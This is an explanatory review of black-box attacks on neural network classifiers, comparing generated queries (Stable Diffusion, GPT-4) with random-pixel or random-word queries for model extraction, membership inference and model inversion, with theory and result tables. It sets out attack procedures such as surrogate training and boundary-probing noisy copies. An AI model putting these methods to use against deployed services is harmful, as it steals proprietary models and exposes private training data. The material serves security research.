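# Generated queries versus random queries in black-box attacks on neural networks

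## Black-box attacks and the two ways of producing queries

In a black-box attack on a neural network, the attacker can send inputs, called queries, and read the network's answers, but cannot inspect its parameters, architecture or training data. The attacker may want a working copy of the network or information about its training data, and in either case has to decide which queries to send. An attacker who has no data can draw queries at random from all the inputs the network accepts, or can produce them with a generative model.

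Black-box attacks usually target commercial prediction services. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer machine learning through programming interfaces that expose only inputs and outputs, typically for a fee per query. The deployed network under attack is called the target model. The attacker uses its outputs to train another network, called the surrogate model, to imitate it.

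A classifier computes one raw score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Some services return all the probabilities, known as the confidence vector, while others return only the top class, known as the hard label. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, also list intermediate cases, such as the top class with its probability, or the top few classes with theirs. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, limited what a target with 256 object classes returned and found that surrogates kept 76 to 84% of the original performance with hard labels alone, 91% with the top two probabilities and 96% with the top five. An experiment that gives one attacker confidence vectors and another hard labels therefore cannot show whose queries were better.

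The attacker lacks the training data because it is expensive and the owner does not share it. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of labelling alone at about $45,000 for 1.8 million images of human actions. Medical or financial records are also confidential.

### The three attacks and their measures

Model extraction means building a surrogate that behaves like the target. Researchers score it in two ways on a test set of n inputs. Write f for the target, g for the surrogate and y for the true label:

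$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

Much of the literature calls agreement "fidelity". Agreement and accuracy differ when the target makes mistakes. If the target labels a cat "dog", a surrogate that also answers "dog" gains agreement but loses accuracy. A thief who wants to run a rival service cares about accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack on the target also wants the surrogate to copy the target's mistakes.

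An attacker cannot realistically expect 100% agreement with the target. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's exact training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, so that the two models differed only because of randomness in training. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. An agreement figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

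Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in the target's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same distribution. The attacker can query the model and guesses which it was. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses, and random guessing achieves 50%. Most attacks produce a score rather than a yes-or-no guess, and the area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.

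Both of these measures are averages, which Carlini and colleagues argue are misleading here. Suppose attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Their balanced accuracy is identical, yet A is a serious breach of privacy and B is useless. A better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack identifies when it may mislabel, say, one non-member in a thousand. A simple attack that labels an example a member whenever the target's error on it is low had a balanced accuracy of 60% on a classifier of small photographs. That accuracy came from recognizing non-members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the attack identified no members.

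In this attack the candidate example is given, but the attacker may need other inputs to prepare. LiRA, the method of Carlini and colleagues, compares the target's output on the candidate with the outputs of many "shadow models", some trained with the candidate and some without it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as widely regarded as the strongest black-box attack at very low false-positive rates. Shadow models need training data, and the game grants the attacker access to the right distribution. Random or generated inputs might serve as substitute training data for an attacker without that access.

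Model inversion means reconstructing inputs from outputs. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, distinguish two versions. With hard labels, the attacker tries to produce a typical member of each class. With confidence vectors, the attacker can try to reconstruct a particular input. The attacker sends many known inputs to the target, trains an inversion model to map each output back to its input, and then gives that model the target's output for an unseen input. Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original and the copy. A second measure is the share of reconstructions that the target assigns to the right class. This measure is weak by itself because image classifiers can assign a class with 99% confidence to pictures no human could recognise, a finding Correia-Silva and colleagues cite from earlier work.

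### Random input-space search

If a target sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour images into ten classes, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In random input-space search, the attacker draws each number independently, sends the resulting image, which looks like television static, to the target, and records the answer as the image's label. For a target that sorts news stories by topic, the attacker strings random words together and records whether the target returns "business" or "sport". Repeating this enough times produces a labelled data set using only queries to the target.

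Correia-Silva and colleagues sent 3 million random-pixel images to each of their targets and could not get even a minimally balanced spread of labels over the classes. This nearly defeats an attacker who receives only hard labels, because a surrogate cannot learn a class that never appears among its examples. Random queries should not all be judged by this result, however, because independent pixels are only their crudest form. Structured noise, which a fixed rule gives edges, shapes or spatial correlation, also involves no learning from real data.

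### Two different things called a generative model

A generative model produces new inputs, such as images or text, usually from a random code or a written instruction. Three families of generative model matter for these attacks.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns short random codes into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The space of codes is called the latent space and has far fewer dimensions than the space of pixels.

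Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to real images in many small steps and teaching a network to reverse each step. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and a text prompt can steer the result.

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It continues a prompt one token at a time.

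What the generator has learned by the time the attack begins matters more to an attacker than its architecture or training method.

Pretrained generators have learned from a wide range of real data. The attacker asks one, such as a diffusion model, for pictures of cats, then of trucks, and sends the results to the target. Ye and colleagues argue that, because the training sets of these generators are so large (they cite 400 million captioned images for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator), the target's own data very probably fall within the range of what the generator has learned. This is plausible for cats and trucks, but less obviously so for specialised medical scans or a factory's internal images. The method also assumes that the attacker knows what each class means, which public services usually disclose.

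An adversarially trained generator starts from random weights, with no prior training on real data, and learns during the attack. In each round, it makes a batch of inputs, which the attacker runs through both target and surrogate. The attacker then trains the surrogate to match the target's outputs and the generator to produce inputs on which the two models still differ. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against extraction, describes this family of methods as synthesising queries that maximise the discrepancy between target and copy. The generator and surrogate compete like the two networks in a GAN, but the generator is not rewarded for realism, so its images need not look like anything recognisable.

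Training a generator during the attack takes many queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that two such attacks, MAZE and DFME, need millions, while the method of Orekondy and colleagues, which sends existing photographs, needs thousands. A pretrained generator needs no queries for training during the attack. It supplies prior knowledge of what real inputs look like, whereas a generator trained during the attack supplies a search procedure, so evidence that one kind works is poor evidence about the other.

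The term "data-free" blurs this further. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorted the attackers' data into four categories: the target's original data, other data from the same problem domain, data from outside it, and artificial data. An attack counts as data-free if it uses only artificial data. But that category includes both plain noise and images from Stable Diffusion, a pretrained generator that Oliynyk and colleagues used in their own data-free attack. The attacker in that case collected no data, but the generator had already learned from an enormous number of images collected by others. "Data-free" therefore describes the attacker's work accurately but is rather misleading about the information that goes into the attack. Of the methods above, random search and an adversarial generator with random starting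 weights are data-free in the stricter sense.

### Real photographs of the wrong things

A third source of queries is real data unrelated to the target's task. Attacks used such data before they used diffusion models, and many experiments treat it as the baseline. The early papers call these queries "random", which can be misleading because the term refers to photographs picked at random from a large public collection, not random pixels.

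Orekondy and colleagues trained four target models and attacked each by querying it with 60,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories, and recording the confidence vectors it returned. With randomly picked photographs, they got these results:

| Target's task | Target's classes also in ImageNet | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
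| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The result on birds is the most striking, because the surrogate reached 89% of the target's accuracy even though its queries included almost none of the 200 species. The target's probabilities for unrelated images evidently reveal a good deal about how it tells one sparrow from another. The surrogate's initial weights may also explain some of its accuracy, since they came from a network trained to classify ImageNet and already encoded useful visual features. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the method as one of two standard extraction attacks.

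Correia-Silva and colleagues used even less of the target's output, only its hard labels. They pooled about 3 million public photographs, discarded the original labels, and relabelled the photographs using targets for seven tasks, ranging from handwritten digits to traffic signs. The surrogates reached at least 96.7% of the target's accuracy on every task. Random pixels had failed to give a usable set of labels with the same targets and roughly the same number of queries. Few of the photographs showed anything the targets were built to recognise, so their advantage did not come from relevance to the task.

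The same experiments also show how easily unequal query budgets distort such comparisons. Surrogates trained on relevant photographs averaged 88.9% of the target's accuracy, while those trained on unrelated photographs averaged 98.8%. But the relevant sets held between roughly 20,000 and 270,000 images and the unrelated set held about 3 million, so these averages don't show that unrelated photographs are better.

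### The question to be settled

Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that extracting a model by training a surrogate is hard without natural data, and that progress in generative modelling would probably solve this problem. Generators have since improved greatly, and Ye and colleagues report that generated data far outperform random pixels and random words in all three attacks. We need a more precise question to find out whether that holds generally, and why.

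The comparison is between two attackers with the same target model, attack, output format and budget of B queries. One draws its B inputs at random, and the other takes them from a generator. The question is which one gets the better score on the measure used for that attack.

To keep the comparison fair, queries used to train an adversarial generator count towards B. So do queries used for augmentation, which alters existing inputs to make new ones, if the attacker needs the target's answers to guide the alterations. Both attackers should also start from the same surrogate, because a network that already recognises fur and wheels can learn from answers that would be of little use to an untrained one. Few published experiments meet all of these conditions. Oliynyk and colleagues come closer than most on the budget because they capped every attack at 45,000 queries, whether the images came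 from the target's original data set, a related one or Stable Diffusion, but they did not include random pixels.

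## Theory: what makes an answer informative

When two attackers have the same query budget, one can beat the other only by getting more informative answers. Some reasons why one answer is more informative than another are mathematical and hold for any target. Others depend on how trained networks happen to behave, and are supported by evidence but not by a general proof.

### How much a label can carry

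Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a label is. If a share $p_i$ of the attacker's queries comes back with label $i$, the entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a ten-class target puts 99% of noise images into one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, so that each of the nine gets one image in 900. Then

$$H(Y) = 0.99\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} + 0.01\log_2 900 \approx 0.014 + 0.098 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

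An attacker whose queries reach all ten classes equally often gets $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per label, about thirty times as much. Over 10,000 queries, that adds up to roughly 33,000 bits instead of 1,100.

Both figures are upper limits, and the proof is short. Treat the target as an unknown function F, and let X be the query and Y the label. The target always gives the same label to the same input, so once the attacker has chosen X, any uncertainty about Y is uncertainty about F. The information that the label gives about the target is therefore

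$$I(F;Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) \le H(Y)$$

An attacker learns nothing from a label they can already predict, even if the labels are balanced overall. For example, an attacker who queried the model with a thousand near-copies of each of ten pictures, one picture per class, would get balanced labels but learn very little.

A guessing game makes the cost of predictable answers concrete. In Freund, Seung and colleagues, in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, the target hides a threshold between 0 and 1 and answers whether a number lies above or below it. The answers so far confine the threshold to an interval. A query that cuts this interval into shares χ and 1−χ yields on average

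$$-\chi\log_2\chi-(1-\chi)\log_2(1-\chi)$$

bits, which is one bit at the midpoint and almost nothing near either end. If the learner always queries the midpoint, its prediction error falls like $2^{-m}$ after m queries. If it queries random numbers, the error falls only like 1/m, because most of them soon land outside the interval, where the learner already knows the answer.

Confidence vectors raise the entropy limit because they can take many more values than a hard label. A service that reports ten probabilities as whole percentages can return about 4.3 trillion different vectors, which raises the limit from 3.32 bits to about 42. Two noise images with the same top class may score 91% and 94%, a difference that depends on the target's weights and that the hard label hides. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model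 Extraction* that d + 1 confidence values are enough to recover every parameter of a logistic regression with d inputs. Confidence vectors provide little information, though, if the target returns nearly the same one every time.

### Information about the wrong inputs

High entropy does not guarantee a good surrogate. Freund and colleagues prove this by adding a second hidden threshold to their game, so that each query tests one of the two. A learner that queries only the first threshold can gain a full bit per query, the maximum, indefinitely. Its prediction error still levels off at a constant above zero, because half of the test questions concern the second threshold.

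Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, turn the same point into a general criticism of a popular method. Active learning is the study of learners that choose which inputs to get labels for, and a standard score for a candidate input, known as BALD, is the information its label should give about the model's parameters. They propose scoring the expected information about predictions instead:

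$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*,\,y}\big[\,H(y_*\mid x_*) - H(y_*\mid x_*, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here x is the query, y is its answer, $x_*$ is a random input of the kind the model will face in use, and $y_*$ is the unknown label of $x_*$. EPIG is high only if the answer to x reduces uncertainty about the labels of such inputs. A query can score high on information about the parameters and close to zero on EPIG. Bickford Smith and colleagues construct a regression problem in which only predictions between 0 and 1 matter, while the learner queries the points M, 2M, and so on up to M². They prove that as M grows, the information these queries give about the parameters goes to infinity, while the information they give about the relevant predictions goes to zero.

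Their simulations show the same failure at finite scale. With two-dimensional inputs, 50 labels and a pool of 100,000 candidates, BALD did much worse than random selection from the pool because it kept choosing inputs at the extremes. Random selection here means drawing from the same distribution as the test inputs, so the result is evidence against queries far from the data and, if anything, against random pixels too.

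An attacker's surrogate faces this gap whenever the queries differ from real inputs. Statisticians call the situation covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, while the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. In model extraction the rule stays exactly the same, since the target supplies the labels in both cases. Write q for the distribution of the queries and p for that of real inputs. For any target f and surrogate g,

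$$\Pr_{p}[g \ne f] \;\le\; \max_x \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \Pr_{q}[g \ne f]$$

If the queries resemble real inputs, the ratio is modest, and a surrogate that matches the target on the queries must also match it on real inputs. If the pixels are instead independent and uniformly random, every 32-by-32 colour image has the same probability, about one in $10^{7398}$. Any photograph is possible, but no attacker will ever draw one, and the ratio is so large that the inequality guarantees nothing.

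A surrogate that matches the target on noise may still match it on real inputs, even without a guarantee. Agreement fails to transfer only if several surrogates fit the target's answers to noise about equally well but disagree on real inputs, and training does not tend to favour the right one. Neither condition need hold when the target and surrogate are both linear, because the same few parameters determine the output for every input. Deep networks are flexible enough to make both conditions plausible, but this is a hypothesis about how they learn.

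The experiments of Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, mostly support it. Their target classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 95.5% accuracy. They queried it with other collections and trained surrogates on the answers:

| Source of queries | Best surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: photographs from the same parent collection | 93.5% |
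| SVHN: photographs of house numbers | 66.6% |
| MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits | 37.2% |

They also made each query by blending a real CIFAR-10 image with an unrelated one, and accuracy fell as the unrelated image's share grew. These results probably reflect both covariate shift and low entropy, since a CIFAR-10 classifier may well assign most handwritten digits to a few classes.

The exception was a target that classified SVHN house numbers. A surrogate trained on its answers to completely random inputs classified real house numbers with over 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues suggest that digits are simpler to recognise, so a surrogate can learn the necessary features even from noise. They did not test this explanation, but the result shows that queries far from the data do not always fail.

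### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Covariate shift concerns what the surrogate learns. The target's output may also vary less between inputs that are far from its training data, which would make its answers less informative. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs often approach one fixed value. That value tends to be close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten balanced classes.

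They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, using three different loss functions, and tested them on shifted inputs. The shifts included noisy and blurred photographs, sketches instead of photographs, and product reviews from different customers. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs. It scored 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. They then measured how far each network's outputs were from the optimal constant. The larger the shift, the closer the outputs came to the constant, and this trend was fairly consistent across datasets, loss functions and architectures.

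Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the network's weights and biases. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by a weight matrix and adds fixed numbers called biases. Features of training inputs lie mostly along the few directions to which the weights respond strongly. Features of shifted inputs line up with those directions less well, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the biases increasingly determine the output. Setting the signal to zero near the end of the network gave an output close to the optimal constant.

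They also proved that, in a simplified class of deep networks with two output classes, the final output can remain large only if the features in each layer lie along a single narrow direction. They hypothesize that shifted inputs usually miss this direction, and their measurements agree with this.

Confidence vectors that barely vary give an attacker little information. Hard labels may barely vary either. If a balanced ten-class target gave exactly 10% to every class, no class would be on top, but in practice the biases will favour some class slightly, and that class could then get the highest score for almost every noise image. This would explain label counts as lopsided as those in the 99% example, but it is an inference, because Kang and colleagues measured how far the outputs lay from the constant, not how often each label appeared. Their shifted inputs were also real images or texts,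 some of them corrupted, and images made of independent random pixels are a more extreme case.

Two exceptions in their experiments limit the argument. One involved adversarial inputs, which are real images with small changes calculated to fool the network. In a classifier of handwritten digits, these produced larger features than ordinary images did and moved the outputs further from the constant. Inputs unlike the training data can therefore still produce strong responses if someone searches for them. An adversarially trained generator performs such a search, which may be why its images can be useful without looking real.

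The other exception does more to weaken the case against random pixels. Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, to photographs of faces and gave them to a network that predicts age. The more noise they added, the further the outputs moved from the constant, whereas blurring the same photographs moved the outputs toward it, as expected. The network predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A target that relies on fine texture might therefore respond strongly to random pixels, so reversion to a constant is at best a tendency.

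### What independent pixels leave out

Real images contain edges, curves and objects, which hardly ever appear when each pixel is drawn independently at random. Suppose an eight-by-eight patch in one colour channel counts as a clean edge if every pixel in the left half is darker than mid-grey and every pixel in the right half is lighter. Each of the 64 random pixels meets its condition with probability one half, so the patch is a clean edge with probability $2^{-64}$, or about one in 18 quintillion. Three million 32-by-32 noise images contain about 1.9 billion such patches per channel, so the chance of finding even one clean edge in a given channel is about one in ten billion.

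Weaker patterns are much more common. If only three quarters of the pixels have to match the pattern, about one patch in 26,000 qualifies. In a three-by-three patch, the left column is dark and the right column light in one case out of 64. Many image networks begin with filters of roughly this size, so noise does activate their first layers. But it fails to produce larger structure, in which many small pieces have to line up.

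Noise images also resemble each other once a network averages over areas. The mean brightness of one channel in a 32-by-32 noise image is about 127.5, with a standard deviation of only 2.3, whereas the mean brightness of photographs ranges from nearly black to nearly white. A feature that averages many independent pixels will therefore have almost the same value for every noise image. Extending this result from simple averages to the complicated features of a trained network is an assumption, but it fits the finding of Kang and colleagues that the signal shrinks mainly in the later layers.

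Suppose a target has an internal feature that detects wheels and raises the score for "truck", and that this feature stays at zero for every noise image. The weight between the feature and the truck score could then take any value without changing the answers to noise queries, so no number of those answers, with or without confidence values, can reveal it. This conclusion follows from the assumption, but it is still a hypothesis that noise leaves important features at zero, and the shrinking signals are only indirect evidence for it.

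If this theory is right, queries can be useful without showing the target's classes. Photographs of furniture contain edges, curves and textures that also help to distinguish birds. This may be why Orekondy and colleagues could copy a bird classifier with pictures that included almost no birds of the relevant species. Structured noise should also help to the extent that the fixed rule used to generate it produces features the target uses.

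### Information that an attacker can use

Shannon's theory measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted enemy message in a cipher that unlimited computation could break. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, even though it is practically useless to someone who cannot decrypt it.

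Their definition therefore includes the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictive models that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X is the lowest expected loss that any of these models can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The usable information from X to Y is the improvement over having no X at all:

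$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, this reduces to Shannon's mutual information. With a restricted $\mathcal{V}$, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, whereas in Shannon's theory processing a message can never increase the information in it.

To apply the definition to model extraction, let Y be the target's answer to a new real input, let X be that input together with the record of past queries and answers, and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain the predictions that the attacker's training methods and computing power can produce. The usable information in the record is the amount by which it improves the attacker's predictions on real inputs. Ten million confidence vectors, at up to 42 bits each, could contain more bits than are needed to store a network with 11 million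 32-bit weights. An attacker with unlimited computing power could test every possible network against those answers, but a real attacker has to train a surrogate by small adjustments to its weights, and may never find the right network even if only one network fits the answers.

The definition also shows why both attackers need the same starting surrogate for a fair comparison. Pretraining the surrogate changes $\mathcal{V}$ but not the target's answer to a query. If only one attacker's surrogate were pretrained, information made usable by the pretraining would be wrongly attributed to the queries.

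Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples if $\mathcal{V}$ is not too complex and the losses are bounded. The error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. This makes usable information more practical than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for images. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare the internal representations of two models, on the grounds that allowing arbitrarily complex mappings between them is unrealistic. The theory specifies what to measure, but experiments are needed to determine whether generated queries score higher than random ones.

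### When unnatural queries work well

Learning theory offers a serious counterargument to the preference for realistic queries. In a membership query, the learner chooses any input and gets its correct label, which is what a prediction service provides. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) analysed membership queries and several other kinds, and gave efficient learning methods for a number of formal problems. One of the other kinds is the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial service that supports equivalence queries, so an attacker has to use membership queries.

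Generated queries are very powerful against linear classifiers. With a single input variable, a binary search locates the boundary to within a thousandth in about ten queries, while randomly drawn examples would take on the order of a thousand. For d variables, Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned an existing algorithm into an attack that finds the boundary's direction to within an error of ε using about 2d log(1/ε) hard labels. They could extract most linear classifiers with nine cents' worth of queries to Amazon's service. These queries don't have to look like real data. Because they ignore the data distribution, they provide no natural way to measure error on real inputs, so success is measured by the distance between the true and estimated parameters.

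Baum and Lang extended the idea to small neural networks in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. They took two examples to which the target network gave opposite answers and queried the midpoint between them. The midpoint's answer always differed from the answer at one end, so they could keep halving the segment until they located a point on the boundary of one of the network's internal units. Further searches nearby gave the unit's weights. On randomly generated target networks with 200 inputs and 200 internal units, the method found at least 197 of the units in each of five trials, and the copies were at least 98% accurate.

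Another of their experiments shows that what a copy needs to learn depends on the distribution of inputs. The target used 200 internal units to compute whether a string of 200 bits contained an odd number of ones. Baum and Lang's method found only 46 of the units, yet the copy was 99.7% accurate, because the missing units mattered only for strings with unusually many or unusually few ones, which hardly ever occur among random strings. Random bits were suitable queries here because the realistic inputs for this task were also random strings, and they are a bad choice only when the real data look different.

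The method failed when people had to label the queries. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how Lang and Baum tried it on handwritten digits in 1992. A typical query was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and the labellers gave very inconsistent answers. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) also describes many of the images as meaningless to the human eye.

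This failure does not carry over to attacks, although it is sometimes a reason to distrust synthetic queries in general. A deterministic target network labels any image, however blurred, and gives the same image the same label each time, so inconsistent answers are not an obstacle for the attacker. The answers may still concern a part of the input space that the surrogate will never need, and a more reliable labeller cannot solve that separate problem.

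A theorem in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) shows that even a learner that can ask any yes/no question about the function it wants to learn can learn far more if it knows the distribution of test inputs. If it knows the distribution, it needs exactly $\lceil\log_2 N(\varepsilon)\rceil$ questions in the worst case, where N(ε) is the smallest number of candidate functions such that every function in the class is within error ε of one of them. If it does not know the distribution, and the same number of questions must be enough for every distribution, it can learn only finite classes of functions. Random labelled examples can do better because, as Freund and colleagues explain, they also show the learner what future inputs will look like.

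The theorem does not rule out extraction without real data, because a network with 32-bit weights belongs to a finite, though enormous, class. But it does show the value of knowing the input distribution, and a pretrained generator can supply an approximation of that distribution before the first query. The value of this approximation depends on how closely the generator's images match the inputs on which the surrogate will have to perform.

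Awasthi and colleagues studied a compromise in which the learner may query only inputs that differ from a real example in a few places. A doctor could interpret a medical record with two or three altered entries, but not one an algorithm had made up entirely. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about the input distribution, such local queries are enough to learn several classes of functions efficiently, including decision trees of moderate size.

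The restriction can also prevent efficient learning. Learners that can choose any query can efficiently learn finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) proves that local queries do not help with automata, even if the learner may change $n^{0.99}$ of a string's n symbols, so the problem remains intractable under standard hardness assumptions. For such targets, the most useful queries are very different from ordinary inputs, even if the learner only has to predict the answers to ordinary inputs.

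## A direct comparison across three attacks

Ye and colleagues sent generated and random queries to the same target models and used the answers for model extraction, membership inference and model inversion. The generated queries did better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. But most of these "generated" queries were noisy copies of a generator's output, so we cannot tell from the margin how much the generator contributed. Other runs in the same paper help separate the effect of the generator from that of the added noise, and their results are much less one-sided.

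### How the attack produces its queries

The attacker starts with a prompt for each class. For CIFAR-10, the prompts described a single member of the class, such as a cat or a truck, in a realistic style with a clear background, and Stable Diffusion XL generated the images. For text targets, GPT-4 wrote news stories and film reviews. The attacker shrinks each image or shortens each text to fit the target, then sends it and receives a confidence vector. If the target assigns the input to a class other than the one in the prompt, the attacker discards it.

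In the second step, the attacker picks one of the remaining images of a class, say a cat, and makes a batch of noisy copies at a small distance from it. If the target labels every copy a cat, the attacker keeps the batch, increases the noise by a fixed amount and makes another batch. The search ends when the target gives any copy a different label. Ye and colleagues describe this as exploring the decision boundary, where the target's label switches from one class to another. They define the step with Gaussian noise, which suits pixels, but do not explain how they added noise to a news story.

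In the last step, the attacker filters the pictures, first averaging the target's confidence vectors for each class to get a central point. For each pair of classes, such as cats and dogs, the attacker then measures how far each cat's confidence vector lies from the central point for dogs, and discards any cat whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, one such pass can remove at most a ninth of the cats, and if the distances follow a normal distribution, it removes about one in 370. The filter partly counteracts the noise step, because a picture that the target scores as halfway between cat and dog has an unusual distance from the dogs.

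For extraction, the attacker trains a surrogate on the remaining generated images. For membership inference, the surrogate also serves as a shadow model. The attacker knows which generated images the surrogate trained on, so they can train a second model to distinguish the surrogate's confidence vectors for those images from its vectors for others. They then apply this second model to the target's confidence vectors for real images to infer whether the target trained on them. For inversion, the attacker trains the inversion model on the same generated images and the target's outputs for them.

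### Generated against random queries

The random attacker uses random input-space search, with pixel noise for the image targets and random-word articles for the text targets. Ye and colleagues do not specify the distribution of the pixels or the list from which they drew the words. They also ran a stronger attacker, who knew the target's architecture and had its training data. The table gives accuracy on real test data, averaged over three runs:

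| Target's task | Target | Surrogate from training data | Surrogate from generated queries | Surrogate from random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 60.7% |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 88.7% | 85.3% | 82.6% | 38.3% |
| Melanoma, yes or no (SkinCancer) | 92.3% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| BBC news stories by topic (BBCNews) | 95.5% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 74.8% |
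| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 86.7% | 85.5% | 80.6% | 62.4% |

The generated queries perform within five points of the training data on every task. Their lead over random queries ranges from 44 points on CIFAR-10 to 8 on SkinCancer. Agreement with the target follows the same pattern, at 83.7% for generated queries against 37.6% for random queries on CIFAR-10, and 89.2% against 83.8% on SkinCancer.

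Random queries were still useful, though. A surrogate that predicts only three of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes can be right at most 30% of the time, so a score of 38.3% means the noise images must have received at least four different labels. Ye and colleagues do not report the label counts, so we cannot tell why noise worked better here than it did for Correia-Silva and colleagues. The better result on digits has a precedent. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier noise-based attack that worked on MNIST classifiers but not on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

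The other two attacks gave these results, with the generated queries first in each pair:

| Dataset | Membership accuracy | Membership AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Reconstruction error | Reconstructions in the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.7% / 53.3% | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.1% / 0.4% | 0.061 / 1.201 | 91.2% / 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.6% / 42.8% | 0.54 / 0.51 | 3.2% / 0.8% | 0.316 / 0.572 | 60.8% / 28.5% |
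| SkinCancer | 69.4% / 57.0% | 0.56 / 0.53 | 4.9% / 2.9% | 0.174 / 0.220 | 78.1% / 51.2% |
| BBCNews | 70.3% / 60.2% | 0.55 / 0.52 | 4.4% / 1.0% | 0.627 / 1.469 | 60.6% / 35.3% |
| IMDB | 67.8% / 50.6% | 0.56 / 0.52 | 3.6% / 1.3% | 0.883 / 1.611 | 61.7% / 32.8% |

The choice of generator made little difference. The CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 81.8% with Open-journey, another image generator, and the IMDB surrogate reached 80.2% with Google's Gemini in place of GPT-4. A longer prompt, written by an automatic tool, gave 81.6% on CIFAR-10.

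### Pictures the generator had probably not seen

Stable Diffusion and GPT-4 may have been trained on these public datasets. To rule this out, Ye and colleagues built a private dataset called PET from frames of ten videos. They filmed four videos of cats themselves and took six of dogs and birds from recent YouTube uploads. On PET, the surrogate reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement with the target. Membership inference reached 67.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.53, and the target assigned 69% of the reconstructions to the right class.

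This is decent evidence that the attack does not depend on a generator having memorised the target's images. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar subjects, because cats, dogs and birds are among the most common subjects in a generator's training data. Frames from the same video also look much alike, and the paper does not state whether they could be split between the training and test sets.

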